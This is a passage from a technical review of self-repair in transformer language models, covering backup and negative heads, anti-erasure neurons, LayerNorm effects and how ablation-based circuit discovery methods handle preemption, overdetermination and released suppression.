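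Several findings count against treating all self-repair as an artifact of this kind. For the backup heads in GPT-2 Small, most of the growth remains when the divisors are fixed. Gong and colleagues also repeated their search for backups using four kinds of replacement, namely zeros, averages, outputs from other prompts and positions, and random values with matching statistics. They scored each search by the probability that it ranks a documented backup above another head. The scores ranged from 0.941 with zeros to 0.974 with averages, so the backups stand out under all four replacements. The backups also responded when the name movers were only weakened, which suggests that the response doesn't depend on an extreme disturbance. Ahmad and colleagues kept upstream neurons within the range of values that matched prompts produce, and later neurons still responded.

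Gupta and colleagues found self-repair without removing any components. They quantized models, storing the weights at lower precision to save memory, which damaged heads but left them active. Later components and normalization still compensated for part of the loss. People run quantized models in practice, so at least some compensation occurs outside laboratory ablations. These results don't determine how much of the compensation on a given prompt comes from a backup that was inactive beforehand.

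Rushing and Nanda doubt that anyone can remove the problem completely, but they suggest limiting it by avoiding zero ablation, freezing LayerNorm during the ablation, or using path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes to later components. Freezing LayerNorm helps separate the sources of repair, but the resulting state is no more natural than that of an ablation without freezing, because the divisor no longer matches the stream it divides, and this mismatch doesn't occur in ordinary runs.

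Researchers could also report how far an intervention moves the model's internal state. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merged models, does this, as Grant and colleagues proposed. At one late layer, its intervention changed the internal state by 5.3% to 14.3% of its length, which was at most 0.6 of the natural spread between prompts. A comparable figure for each head ablation would let readers judge whether the repair came from a plausible state.

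A more drastic remedy is to study models that have no LayerNorm. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed every LayerNorm from all the GPT-2 models with only a small drop in accuracy. For GPT-2 XL, the loss on held-out text rose by 0.03. These versions have no divisor that could change when a head is removed, so a component's term in the final sum is its exact direct effect, and any self-repair would have to come from later heads and MLP layers. Baroni and colleagues also found that neurons known for regulating GPT-2's confidence are inactive in these versions, so a backup found there would still need checking in the original model.

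## Heads and neurons that suppress a token until its promoter is removed

Like normalization, components that suppress the answer can produce repair without any backup. They suppress it less once the components that promote it are removed, and this makes up for the loss. In GPT-2 Small, heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the score of "Mary" relative to "John" in the intact run, and they lower it less when the name movers are removed. Some neurons in other models also suppress the answer less after a head is removed.

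### How copy suppression works

Wang and colleagues found heads 10.7 and 11.10 on name prompts and guessed that they help the model "hedge", which would reduce the penalty for confident mistakes. McDougall and colleagues, in *Copy Suppression*, then studied what head 10.7 does on ordinary web text. They found one main function, which works in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
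2. At the last word, the suppressing head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head writes a vector into the residual stream that lowers the logit of "love".

The right continuation, "war", becomes more probable as a result.

They checked steps 2 and 3 against the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, if the head attended only to that token, the token's own logit would be among the ten that fell most. For 95.7% of tokens, when the stream at the last position points toward predicting that token, the head matches it more strongly than any other.

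To estimate how much of the head's behavior copy suppression covers, they deleted everything else the head does. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from each of these they kept only the part that lowers that token's own score. They then calculated

effect explained = 1 − D(partial) / D(full)

Here D is the average KL divergence, which measures how far the altered next-token probabilities are from the intact ones. The "partial" run keeps only copy suppression, and the "full" run replaces the head's whole direct effect with its average. The result was 76.9%, so copy suppression accounts for most of what the head does.

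Head 10.7 improves GPT-2 Small's predictions on average, although it hurts on almost as many individual completions as it helps. It hurts on the name task because the copied token, "Mary", is the right answer. McDougall and colleagues note that even on this task, the negative heads don't lower "Mary" enough to change the model's top prediction.

McDougall and colleagues offer several theories of why such heads form. The heads might reduce overconfidence, since removing head 10.7's direct effect moves the model from overconfident to underconfident. They might also correct naive copying by earlier heads, which McDougall and colleagues suggest testing by checking when each kind of head appears in training.

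Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, provide some evidence of this kind. For a period early in training, Pythia models prefer the repeated name, "John", to "Mary". At the low point, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the right name on only 31.7% of prompts. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the outputs of the heads that copied "John" with averages, the margin for "Mary" rose by 0.80 logits. At that stage, the head that lowers "John" in the fully trained model gave the repeated name less than 1% of its attention. Copying therefore came before suppression, as the correction theory predicts, but this order doesn't prove that copying caused the suppressor to form.

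This Pythia head lowers the logit of the wrong name, so it helps the model on the name task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) likewise describes a negative head in GPT-2 Medium, 19.1, that seems to lower the logit of the repeated name. A head that lowers the logit of whatever token it attends to can therefore suppress or support "Mary", depending on which name it attends to.

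### What the name movers do to the negative heads

In GPT-2 Small, the name movers determine which name the negative heads attend to. McDougall and colleagues replaced the signal that heads 10.7 and 11.10 receive from the name movers with the signal from a prompt containing three unrelated names. Both heads then attended about equally to "Mary" and "John". On average, attention to "Mary" exceeded attention to "John" by 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

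When a negative head attends equally to both names, it lowers their logits by similar amounts, so it has little effect on the margin between them. The head may still be suppressing "Mary", which would appear in the logit of "Mary" but barely in the margin.

To estimate the negative heads' share of self-repair, they recorded each later component's contribution to the margin in the intact run, x, and after the ablation of the name movers, y. The share for component c is

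(y_c − x_c) / Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ)

where the sum covers all the later components. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together account for the 39% mentioned earlier.

That figure may include more than released suppression. Wang and colleagues saw the effect of head 10.7 turn positive in their own ablation, so part of its rise may be support for "Mary". The head could support "Mary" by attending more to "John" than to "Mary" and so suppressing "John", although McDougall and colleagues' measurement of attention shows no sign of this. The denominator is also a net total, so if the effects of some later heads fell after the ablation, the total shrinks and every other head's share looks larger.

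Backup heads make up part of the remaining repair, and they respond to the name movers in the opposite way:

| Head | When the name movers promote "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" | When the name movers are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | attends to "Mary" more | lowers its score | lowers it less |
| Backup | attends to "Mary" less | raises its score | raises it more |

The two kinds of head also seem to respond to different signals. The part of a name mover's output that directly raises the logit of "Mary" points along that token's unembedding vector. When McDougall and colleagues strengthened this part in the negative heads' input, the heads attended more to "Mary". But when they removed this part from the changes in the name movers' output, most backup heads contributed about as much as before. The backups must therefore be responding mainly to something else in the name movers'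 output, which nobody has identified. The simple account of copy suppression is also incomplete for head 10.7, because the rest of the name movers' signal contributed slightly more to its preference for "Mary" than the part along the unembedding vector.

### One suppressor can hold back another

When head 10.7 lowers the prediction of a token, head 11.10 has less left to suppress. Removing 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress the token more. McDougall and colleagues describe this as 11.10 backing up 10.7.

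If the effect is the lowering of "Mary" rather than the model's prediction of it, head 10.7 is the primary and 11.10 is a backup. This looks like partial overdetermination, because 11.10 already lowers "Mary" in the intact run. The same head can therefore be a backup for one effect and a suppressor for another.

Ahmad and colleagues found related evidence when they gradually moved the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 toward their values on a prompt with the names exchanged. Head 10.7 responded far more strongly than any other head. Head 11.10 responded irregularly, but when the researchers also moved 10.7 toward its value on the exchanged prompt, 11.10's response to the name movers became almost linear and nearly quadrupled.

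They also found that five heads they list as backups gained influence as the name movers' signal weakened, and they classify these heads as counterweights, their term for units that oppose the main component. But their rule identifies a counterweight by the slope of its response as the main component's signal changes, and a gradual backup has the same slope. As a group, the backups already supported "Mary" in the intact run, so the two-way split in *Copy Suppression* fits better than one label for all the heads, although some individual backups may have opposed "Mary".

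### Anti-erasure neurons

McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers in Chinchilla suppress the top token less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda traced this kind of response to individual neurons and called it anti-erasure.

In their example, an early component P adds x to a token's logit. A later component N reads P's output and, in response, subtracts 0.7x from the same logit. Together they add 0.3x. If a researcher removes P, N has nothing to respond to, so its −0.7x disappears too. The logit falls by 0.3x, although P's direct effect was x, so the formula for self-repair gives 0.7x.

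The example requires N to respond to P. A third component might instead drive both, making P raise the token's logit and N lower it without P influencing N. Rushing and Nanda do not count this as erasure. If a researcher removed P, N would still subtract 0.7x and the logit would fall by the full x. Showing that one component erases another therefore requires seeing its negative contribution weaken when the other is removed, not just seeing that contribution in the intact run.

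For their first measurement, they ablated head 10.11 in the second-to-last layer of Pythia-160M. They took the 2% of tokens on which the final MLP layer repaired the most, and for each token they found the neuron whose contribution rose the most. In most cases this neuron lowered the correct token's logit in the intact run and lowered it less after the ablation.

To find how much of the repair comes from a few neurons, they then ablated head 30.8 in Llama 7B and looked at the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. In over 40% of these cases, a single neuron repaired at least 10% of the head's direct effect, which is a large share for one of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer.

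Different neurons do this on different tokens. The researchers took the 2% of tokens where Pythia's head 10.11 had the most repair and listed the ten neurons that repaired the most on each one. No neuron was on the list for more than 16% of these tokens. Someone who tested one neuron on many prompts could easily conclude that it hardly ever suppresses anything.

These figures may not fully describe MLP repair. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the neurons in the final layer barely change after an ablation, while the other 40% change by small amounts that partly cancel. The largest rises can therefore add up to more than the whole layer's repair. Rushing and Nanda also chose the top neuron after seeing which one rose most, so some of its rise may be chance variation between runs.

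### Applying the three-way test

Let x be 1 logit. For the anti-erasure example, the three steps of the test give the following results, with the logit measured relative to the rest of the model's contribution.

| Run | P | N | Logit from P and N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | +1 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| P removed, N free to respond | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P removed, N frozen | 0 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

As with the erasing MLPs in Chinchilla, this is neither early preemption nor overdetermination by P and N, because N was already active in the intact run and only made the token less likely. The same is true of heads 10.7 and 11.10 to the extent that their contributions rise toward zero.

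P affects the logit by two routes, a direct one worth +1 and one through N worth −0.7. Its net contribution is 0.3, and removing P lowers the logit by that amount, so ablation doesn't underestimate P here. The direct effect of 1 is larger because it leaves out the suppression that P causes through N.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, encountered this kind of cancellation while studying a faster way to find important components. The method uses the gradient of the model's score to estimate the effect of replacing each component, without running the model again for each one. If a component contributes +1 through its direct route and −0.95 through its indirect route, its total effect is 0.05. A 5% error in the indirect route can reduce the estimate to 0.0025, making the component look twenty times less important than it is. To reduce such errors, they repeat the estimate with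 the gradient through one layer at a time set to zero, which is equivalent to freezing that layer at its intact output.

They also divide a component's direct effect by its total effect to look for cancellation. The anti-erasure example gives 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Two of the three components that their fix rescued most clearly had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, while the median among components with any direct effect was 0.77. But a high ratio doesn't show whether suppression weakened or a backup took over. A head with a direct effect of 0.5 and a total effect of 0.2 has a ratio of 2.5 in either case.

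### When the token would have won anyway

One might object that the answer often survives the ablation. If "Mary" still ranks first without the name movers, something else must have been able to produce it, which would make this a case of preemption or overdetermination.

Something else must support "Mary" in that case, but it needn't be the component that did the repairing. A suppressor that stops suppressing only raises its own contribution to zero, so it can't put a token ahead of competing tokens unless other components promote it.

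The numbers in the table below are invented. The primary always adds 2 to the token's lead over its closest rival, and the suppressor always contributes 0 when the primary is removed. "Others" are all the remaining components.

| Case | Others, intact run | Suppressor, intact run | Lead, intact run | Lead, primary removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.3 | −1.4 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| B | +1 | −1.4 | 1.6 | 1 |
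| C | +1 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | −0.3 | −1.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

In case A, the token loses first place when the primary is removed, so the primary is a cause of the win by the simple test. The suppressor restores 1.4 of the 2 missing logits, but no separate cause of the win was available.

In case B, the token wins with or without the primary. The other components give it a lead of 1, which is enough without the primary. The primary and the suppressor it triggers add a net 0.6, which would also be enough alone. The win is therefore overdetermined, but the second sufficient cause is the group of other components, which doesn't include the suppressor. The 1.4 logits of self-repair don't measure that group's contribution.

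In case C, the suppressor completely cancels the primary in the intact run, so the other components supply the whole lead with or without the primary. Removing the primary therefore leaves the score unchanged without any separate process having to take over. Case C is the most likely to mislead because this result looks like perfect compensation by a backup.

Only case D needs a backup. There, the other components together slightly opposed the token in the intact run. After the removal they favored it by 0.5, so some of them must have started contributing or begun contributing more. Case D therefore involves preemption or partial overdetermination.

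In case C, if we freeze the suppressor at −2 and remove the primary, the lead falls to −1. Halpern's 2015 definition therefore counts the primary as a cause of the win, which is odd because the primary added nothing on balance. As in the example of the train and the rejoining tracks, the frozen state seems too abnormal to be strong evidence of causation.

GPT-2 Small still gets most name prompts right without the name movers and the eight documented backups. Whether they resemble case B or case D depends on what the remaining heads contributed to each prompt in the intact run, which the published averages don't show.

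### How one repair figure can contain both

A total for self-repair counts released suppression and added support alike. To separate them, we can split each component's rise at zero. If b is its contribution in the intact run and b′ its contribution after the removal, then

released suppression = min(0, b′) − min(0, b)

added support = max(0, b′) − max(0, b)

The two parts always sum to b′ − b. The split has to come before any adding up, as this example of two heads in one layer shows:

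| | b | b′ | Released suppression | Added support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing head | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Backup head | +0.5 | +0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Whole layer | +0.1 | +0.7 | 0 | 0.6 |

Half of the repair came from a suppressor, but judging by its total alone, the layer looks like a weakly active backup that became more active.

Rushing and Nanda's neurons are a real example. On most of the tokens they plotted for Pythia-160M, the final MLP layer as a whole raised the correct token's logit in the intact run, but the neuron that repaired the most lowered it. If we measured only the whole layer, it would look like it was already helping.

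The mixture also differs between models. In GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, the top repairing neurons typically had negative contributions in the intact run. In Llama 7B, only the top neuron did. The other leading neurons were not suppressors on the typical token, so the increases in their contributions may include support that head 30.8 had been suppressing, or existing support that grew.

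## What each reading implies for claims about circuits

Researchers often summarize ablation studies by naming a circuit, a subset of a model's components that they claim produces a behavior. They may mean that these components produced a particular output, that the other components do not matter, or that removing the circuit would remove the ability. Self-repair affects each of these claims differently, depending on what the compensating components were doing in the intact run.

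| Claim about the primary | Early preemption | Overdetermination | Released suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| It produced this output | true, and the backup was not a cause | incomplete, because the other process was also enough | true if the output would have failed without it |
| It does not matter, since removing it changed little | false | false | partly right, because its support and the suppression it triggered nearly cancelled |
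| Removing it removes the ability | false, because the backup takes over | false, because the other process was already enough | depends on the rest of the model, since the suppressor supplies no ability |

A claim about what produced an output concerns the intact run, and ablation only provides evidence for it. If the backup was inactive, naming the primary is a complete answer, and listing the backup as a producer is wrong. If both processes ran at full strength, naming only one leaves out a process that would have been enough by itself. A suppressor lowered the logit, so it belongs in an account of the logit's exact value, but it did not help put the token first.

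Claims that a component does not matter usually rest on a small loss after ablation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that this evidence can mislead, using name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 Small. On 1,000 name prompts, they replaced the head's output with its output on a prompt containing three unrelated names, and the margin for the right name fell by only 0.29. When they instead ran the model on the unrelated names and inserted the head's output from the original prompt, the margin rose by 2.58, more than for any other head. The small loss is compatible with all three readings in the table, so it can't support the claim by itself.

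An ordinary ablation tests whether removing a component removes an ability, because this test should leave later components free to respond. Zeroing GPT-2 Small's three name movers barely reduces the margin, so the model can still pick the right name, whatever the backups were doing before the ablation. But we can't predict from this result what removing another component would do.

Removing more components can do less damage. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found, the margin fell by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the circuit alone did more damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The other 118 heads added 1.44 to the margin when the circuit was intact, but pushed toward the wrong name by 1.08 when it was removed. Part of the damage from removing the circuit therefore came from the remaining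 heads.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests that a circuit should pass. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F(C) the average margin when every head outside C is mean-ablated. The symbol ∖ means "without".

- Faithfulness: the gap |F(M) − F(C)| should be small, so that the circuit alone does about as well as the model.
- Completeness: for every subset K of the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small, so that the circuit and the model still match after both lose the same heads.
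- Minimality: for every component v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other circuit components for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large, so that v makes a difference at least once K is gone.

The 26-head circuit in "Interpretability in the Wild" has a faithfulness gap of 0.46, so it keeps 87% of the model's margin of 3.56. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads has a gap of only 0.1, so faithfulness gives no reason to include the backup heads.

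Wang and colleagues introduce completeness with a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and combines their results with an "or". Either circuit alone is faithful. But if we remove the circuit we found from both the explanation and the model, nothing remains of the explanation, while the model still succeeds using the other circuit. They want an explanation to include both circuits because "these are both used in the model's computation".

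That reason is sound for their example, which is a case of overdetermination, but not for a preempted backup, which the model did not use. The criterion still requires the backup, as we can see with invented numbers like those in the three-way test. Suppose the primary contributes 2, the rest of the model always contributes −1, and our circuit contains the primary but not one later component. That component contributes b in the intact run, b′ after we remove the primary, and 0 when we ablate it.

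| Case | b | b′ | Faithfulness gap | Incompleteness when K is the primary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early preemption | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Partial overdetermination | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Symmetric overdetermination | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Suppressor | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The faithfulness gap is the size of b, and the incompleteness is the size of b′. In the first row, the circuit explains the intact run perfectly but fails the completeness test because it omits a component that contributed nothing to that run. The first three rows have the same incompleteness, so a high incompleteness score doesn't show whether the missing component was silent, partly active or fully active.

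A silent backup can also pass the minimality test. If the circuit includes the backup, removing it from the otherwise intact circuit leaves the score in the first row unchanged. But the test allows K to be the primary, and with the primary gone, removing the backup lowers the score by 2. Wang and colleagues found a K for every component of their circuit that gave a change of at least 1% of the model's margin. This rules out irrelevant heads, but it doesn't establish that each head helped in the intact run.

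Fully checking completeness is impractical because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets built up one node at a time to make the score as bad as possible. The first two methods gave small scores for their circuit and larger ones for the smaller circuit. The third found subsets with scores up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin, and similarly high scores for the smaller circuit. The worst subsets usually mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues did not explain them. Adding eight backups therefore made the circuit more complete, but it still did not capture how the model responds to every kind of damage.

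### One output or behavior under damage

The criteria combine two goals. A circuit for one actual output should contain the components whose contributions led to that output on that prompt. The evidence for it has to come from the intact run and from tests that hold other components at their intact values. A circuit for behavior under damage should predict what the model does after particular components are lost. It has to include backups, even those that are silent in the intact run, and it is incomplete unless it specifies which losses it covers.

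The 26-head circuit includes both heads that helped produce "Mary" and heads that would have done so only after an ablation, so a reader can't tell which kind a head is from its inclusion in the circuit.

Whether a circuit should include a silent backup depends on the circuit's use. The backup does not belong in an explanation of why the model gave an answer, because it did not cause that answer, but it is needed to predict what happens when someone prunes or edits the model. Mueller suggests that missed causes may partly explain why the components that interventions mark as most important are not always the best places to edit.

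### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues designed a method for the second kind of circuit, called conditional co-ablation. The researcher names a primary set S, such as the three name movers, and the method looks for components that matter more once S is gone. For each candidate component u, it needs the next-token logits from four runs:

1. the intact model, z₀
2. the model with u ablated, z(u)
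3. the model with S ablated, z(S)
4. the model with both ablated, z(S, u)

The effect of u is δ = z₀ − z(u) with S present and δ′ = z(S) − z(S, u) with S removed. The score is the growth in the size of that effect:

score(u) = E(δ′) − E(δ), where E(v) is the average over prompts of Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²

Here pᵢ is the probability that the intact model gives token i, and v̄ is the average of v weighted by those probabilities. E is the variance of the logit change across the vocabulary, with more weight on tokens the intact model gives higher probability. Raising every logit equally does not affect E, since it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The method can be used without knowing the right answer. All candidates share runs 1 and 3, so scoring the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 Small takes 284 passes over the prompts.

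If we square the contributions in the earlier table as a rough stand-in for E, the silent backup scores 4, the partly active one 3.75, the fully active one 0, and the suppressor −0.25. The score therefore favors backups that the primary was holding back. It is zero for any component that contributes the same amount with or without the primary, however important that component is.

Gong and colleagues' proof that intact-run measurements can't do this job in general uses two candidates, a backup b and an irrelevant component n, both with activation 1. Let q be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is absent, and let w be some direction in the logits. The model's output is

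z = z_base + [q + (1 − q)·a_b]·w

where a_b is the backup's activation and n does not appear at all. With the primary set present, the bracket equals 1 whatever a_b is. Ablating b changes nothing, ablating n changes nothing, and the output's derivative with respect to either activation is zero. The two candidates therefore have identical measurements in the intact model. Once the primary set is removed, the bracket equals a_b, which is 1, so the backup repairs the output perfectly. Ablating b now removes w from the logits, while ablating n still does nothing.

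When q and a_b are each 0 or 1, q + (1 − q)·a_b equals q ∨ a_b, the equation for overdetermination. The proof therefore also applies to a component that was already active but not needed. As in Halpern's rewritten forest fire, b counts as preempted only if (1 − q)·a_b is a separate variable, such as a head's output that was zero in the intact run.

A second result breaks this growth down into interactions between components. For a candidate u and one primary component s, define their interaction as the effect of ablating both minus the sum of their separate effects. For three or more components, the interaction is what remains of their joint effect after subtracting the separate effects and all smaller interactions. The change in u's effect, δ′ − δ, equals the sum of every interaction that includes u and at least one member of S. With three name movers there are seven such terms: three pairs,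 three triples, and one group of four. Two ablations of u give the total, so the seven terms don't have to be measured separately. But positive and negative terms can cancel in the total, and it doesn't show which name mover a backup responds to.

### How well it works

On the name task, Gong and colleagues compared methods by ROC-AUC, the probability that a method ranks a documented backup head above another head. Random guessing gives 0.5.

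| Method | Runs it compares | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating one head at a time | intact model only | 0.603 |
| AtP* with its correction for cancellation | intact model only | 0.665 |
| Size of the effect once the name movers are gone | ablated model only | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | both | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states. When Gong and colleagues applied the same comparison to AtP*, a gradient method, AtP* reached a ROC-AUC of 0.938. To test whether any disturbance of similar size would do as well, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage they caused. Removing these sets gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.40, which is below chance.

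The 0.941 measures agreement with an existing list, not success at finding dormant heads. A score that closely follows the procedure used to produce the list reaches 0.971, and the list includes heads 9.0 and 9.7, whose outputs can't respond to the name movers.

The researchers also tested whether the method can complete a circuit. They measured how much a circuit's margin falls when it loses the name movers and compared this with the fall in the whole model. For a circuit without backups, the two falls differed by 0.47. Adding the eight highest-scoring heads cut the difference to 0.24, while adding random heads gave 0.50. For the documented circuit, which includes the backups, the difference was 0.30.

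This test is narrower than the one Wang and colleagues defined. It covers only one choice of K, the name movers, and compares how far the margin falls rather than the margin itself, so a circuit whose margin is off by the same amount before and after the removal still gets a perfect score. Ranking heads by their effect after the removal reduced the difference further, to 0.18. But when Gong and colleagues ablated those heads along with the name movers, the result matched the documented knockout less closely, so heads can fill the gap without being the ones that normally do.

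Beyond the documented backups, the evidence is weaker. The same team removed name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads or duplicate-token heads, and measured each candidate's repair as the further loss when they froze it at its output from the intact model. The score agreed with this measure in 11 of 12 held-out tests, but the average rank correlation was only +0.123 (95% interval 0.047 to 0.201), where 1 is perfect agreement. The score therefore predicts which components do the repairing only slightly better than chance.

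Released suppression may account for some of the disagreement. Freezing a suppressor at full strength after the primary is removed lowers the margin, so the suppressor counts as a repairer under the freezing measure. But its conditional score is negative because the suppressor's effect shrinks when the primary is removed. The two measures should disagree wherever suppressors account for much of the repair, though Gong and colleagues do not report whether this explains the result.

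They also tested eight other models from six architecture families on repeated text, where induction heads account for much of the models' performance. The heads the method selected completed the circuit better than random heads in all eight models, but better than each model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

### Why standard searches miss redundant parts

Most circuit searches start from the intact run, replace one component's output or one connection with its value on another prompt, and keep whatever causes a large enough change. Researchers call this noising. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains what noising misses by sorting a component's incoming connections into three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs every input, an OR gate needs any one input, and an ADDER gate sums its inputs.

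Replacing one input of an OR gate barely changes the output, because the other input is still there. A search that tests connections one by one therefore discards the first input it tests. It keeps the second, because replacing the second after the first is gone changes the output a lot. The resulting circuit contains only one of the two inputs, and which one depends on the order of testing. Methods that estimate each effect from a gradient tend to find neither.

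Under early preemption, a circuit search could also go wrong in a worse way. If a backup compensates almost fully for the primary, a search that tests the primary first may discard it and then keep the backup. The resulting circuit would be faithful but would contain the preempted cause instead of the actual one.

Mueller argues that preemption is nonetheless easier to discover than overdetermination. A researcher who has found the primary component can ablate it and look for components that start to matter. If two processes are each sufficient and neither has been found, there is no obvious place to start. He also rejects the view that missing a few components is acceptable. If models encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, a search that misses redundant components will systematically miss those kinds.

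### Remedies and what they can find

Mueller's remedy is to test components in both directions, by removing a component where it is active and injecting a high activation where it is inactive. A component enters the circuit if removing it hurts the behavior or injecting a high activation produces the behavior. Injection can find overdetermining causes, because each is enough by itself to cause the behavior. It can also find a silent backup if the injected activation makes the backup write the answer. But this shows only that the backup can produce the answer, not that it did so in the original run.

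Chen and colleagues use a stricter version of injection called denoising, which runs the model on the altered prompt and copies in values from the intact run. Restoring a single AND input then does nothing, while restoring a single OR input brings back the effect. They run both a noising and a denoising search and sort the connections by where they appear: noising alone for AND, denoising alone for OR, and both for ADDER. The sorting works only if the two searches keep about the same number of connections, since a larger noising circuit would lead them to misclassify some ADDER inputs as AND.

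In GPT-2 Small, the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, and removing one input had little effect. This is perhaps the closest researchers have come to finding overdetermination inside a language model, because each connection's value from the intact run could restore part of the effect. But it doesn't demonstrate overdetermination, since the classification depends on cutoffs and on averages over prompts, and the effect is one component's response, not the model's top token. ADDER gates also contributed much more to the output than the other two kinds, which agrees with Mueller's point that redundant causes in these models are mostly additive.

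Chen and colleagues measure completeness by removing a circuit from the model once and seeing how much damage this does. By this test, the circuits found by the combined search are more complete than ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues instead compare the circuit with the model under many knockouts. The combined circuits are about as faithful as ordinary ones, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the advantage of the combined search hard to demonstrate directly.

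Denoising can't find a backup that was silent in the intact run, because copying its output copies almost nothing. Copying its input could activate it, since the altered run has no primary signal to suppress it, but the connection from the backup to the output would still look irrelevant. Denoising does find the four backups in GPT-2 Small that most resemble name movers, because their intact outputs, unlike a silent backup's, already carried the name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads by how much their intact outputs raise the margin in a run on unrelated names, and these four came between 4th and 12th. When the heads were ranked by the loss from replacing each one in the intact run, the four fell to between 15th and 128th.

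The gap between the two measurements is what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the interaction. Let Y be the margin in each of four runs, with "intact" and "altered" referring to the two prompts:

interaction = Y(intact) − Y(altered, head from intact) − Y(intact, head from altered) + Y(altered)

With an "or" between the head and the rest of the model, the first three terms are 1 and the last is 0, so the interaction is −1. With an "and", it is +1. For a silent backup, every version of the head's output is about zero, so the interaction is also about zero, and neither measurement detects the backup.

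They also measured how the effect of ablating each backup changes once the name movers are gone, which does expose silent backups. For 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 the change was at most 0.02, so the name movers were not reducing their effect. The effect of 10.6 grew by 0.10 and that of 11.9 by 0.07. Head 10.2 went from +0.05 to +0.31, which is the closest of these to early preemption. But it copies both names, so a small effect on the margin doesn't mean it was silent. Head 11.2 went from −0.36 to +0.24, so it changed from a suppressor to a supporter.

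Two remedies change how researchers use gradients. The cancellation fix in Kramár and colleagues' AtP* can recover a primary component masked by a suppressor or a backup, but AtP* did little better than other intact-run methods at finding the backups. Gong and colleagues group AtP* with a 2025 method from Edin and colleagues, *Correcting gradient-based circuit localization via interaction-aware backpropagation*, as corrections for the distortions that self-repair causes. The proof by Gong and colleagues covers only ordinary derivatives, so it doesn't show what a method with modified gradients could find.

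| Method | Early preemption | Overdetermination | Released suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one component at a time | finds the primary if repair is incomplete, misses a silent backup | misses both causes if the effect levels off | finds the suppressor |
| Removal and injection, as Mueller proposes | finds both if the injected value is suitable | finds both | finds the suppressor |
| Noising and denoising, as Chen and colleagues combine them | finds the primary, usually misses a silent backup | finds both | finds the suppressor but not its sign |
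| AtP* | recovers a masked primary, misses a silent backup | probably misses both if the effect levels off | recovers the masked primary |
| Conditional co-ablation | finds the backup once the primary is known | finds the second cause only if the effect levels off | gives a negative score as the suppressor eases off |
| Interaction between groups, with each head's intact effect | positive, with a small intact effect | positive if the effect levels off, zero if contributions add | positive, with a negative intact effect |

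The last two methods can't distinguish a silent backup from a second cause whose effect has levelled off unless the component's own output in the intact run is also known, because both seem to have no effect until the primary component is removed.

### The reply from imperfect repair

Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair may not be a serious problem for circuit analysis. The analysis only has to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit, not measure its exact effect. A few components matter far more than the rest, and repair on ordinary text is usually incomplete, so the important components stay above the cutoff even when repair hides a large fraction of their effect.

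For example, suppose the cutoff is 0.05 logits and later components make up 70% of every loss. Removing a head that contributes 1 logit still causes a loss of 0.3, so the head stays in the circuit. But removing a head that contributes 0.1 logits causes a loss of only 0.03, so that head drops out.

Head 9.9 gives the reply some support. It ranks 1st under denoising and 12th under noising, so it would still be included in a circuit of 26 heads. The reply is more plausible when the aim is to find components than when it is to compare them, because the amount of repair varies between heads and tokens.

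Rushing and Nanda list exceptions. Repair can be complete, or more than complete, on narrow sets of prompts or with certain ablation methods, and components near the cutoff can end up on the wrong side of it when some are repaired more than others. Many circuit studies use such narrow prompts. On the name task in GPT-2 Medium, head rankings under noising and denoising had a correlation of only 0.15. That figure covers all heads, including many with tiny effects, so the few most important ones could still be stable. But the low correlation is a reason to check whether a circuit is stable.

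The reply also doesn't work for a silent backup, because it depends on an effect large enough to survive being reduced, and a silent backup has no effect in the intact run. Overlooking the backup is harmless when explaining one actual output, but the backup is the component most likely to make false a claim that removing the circuit would remove the ability.
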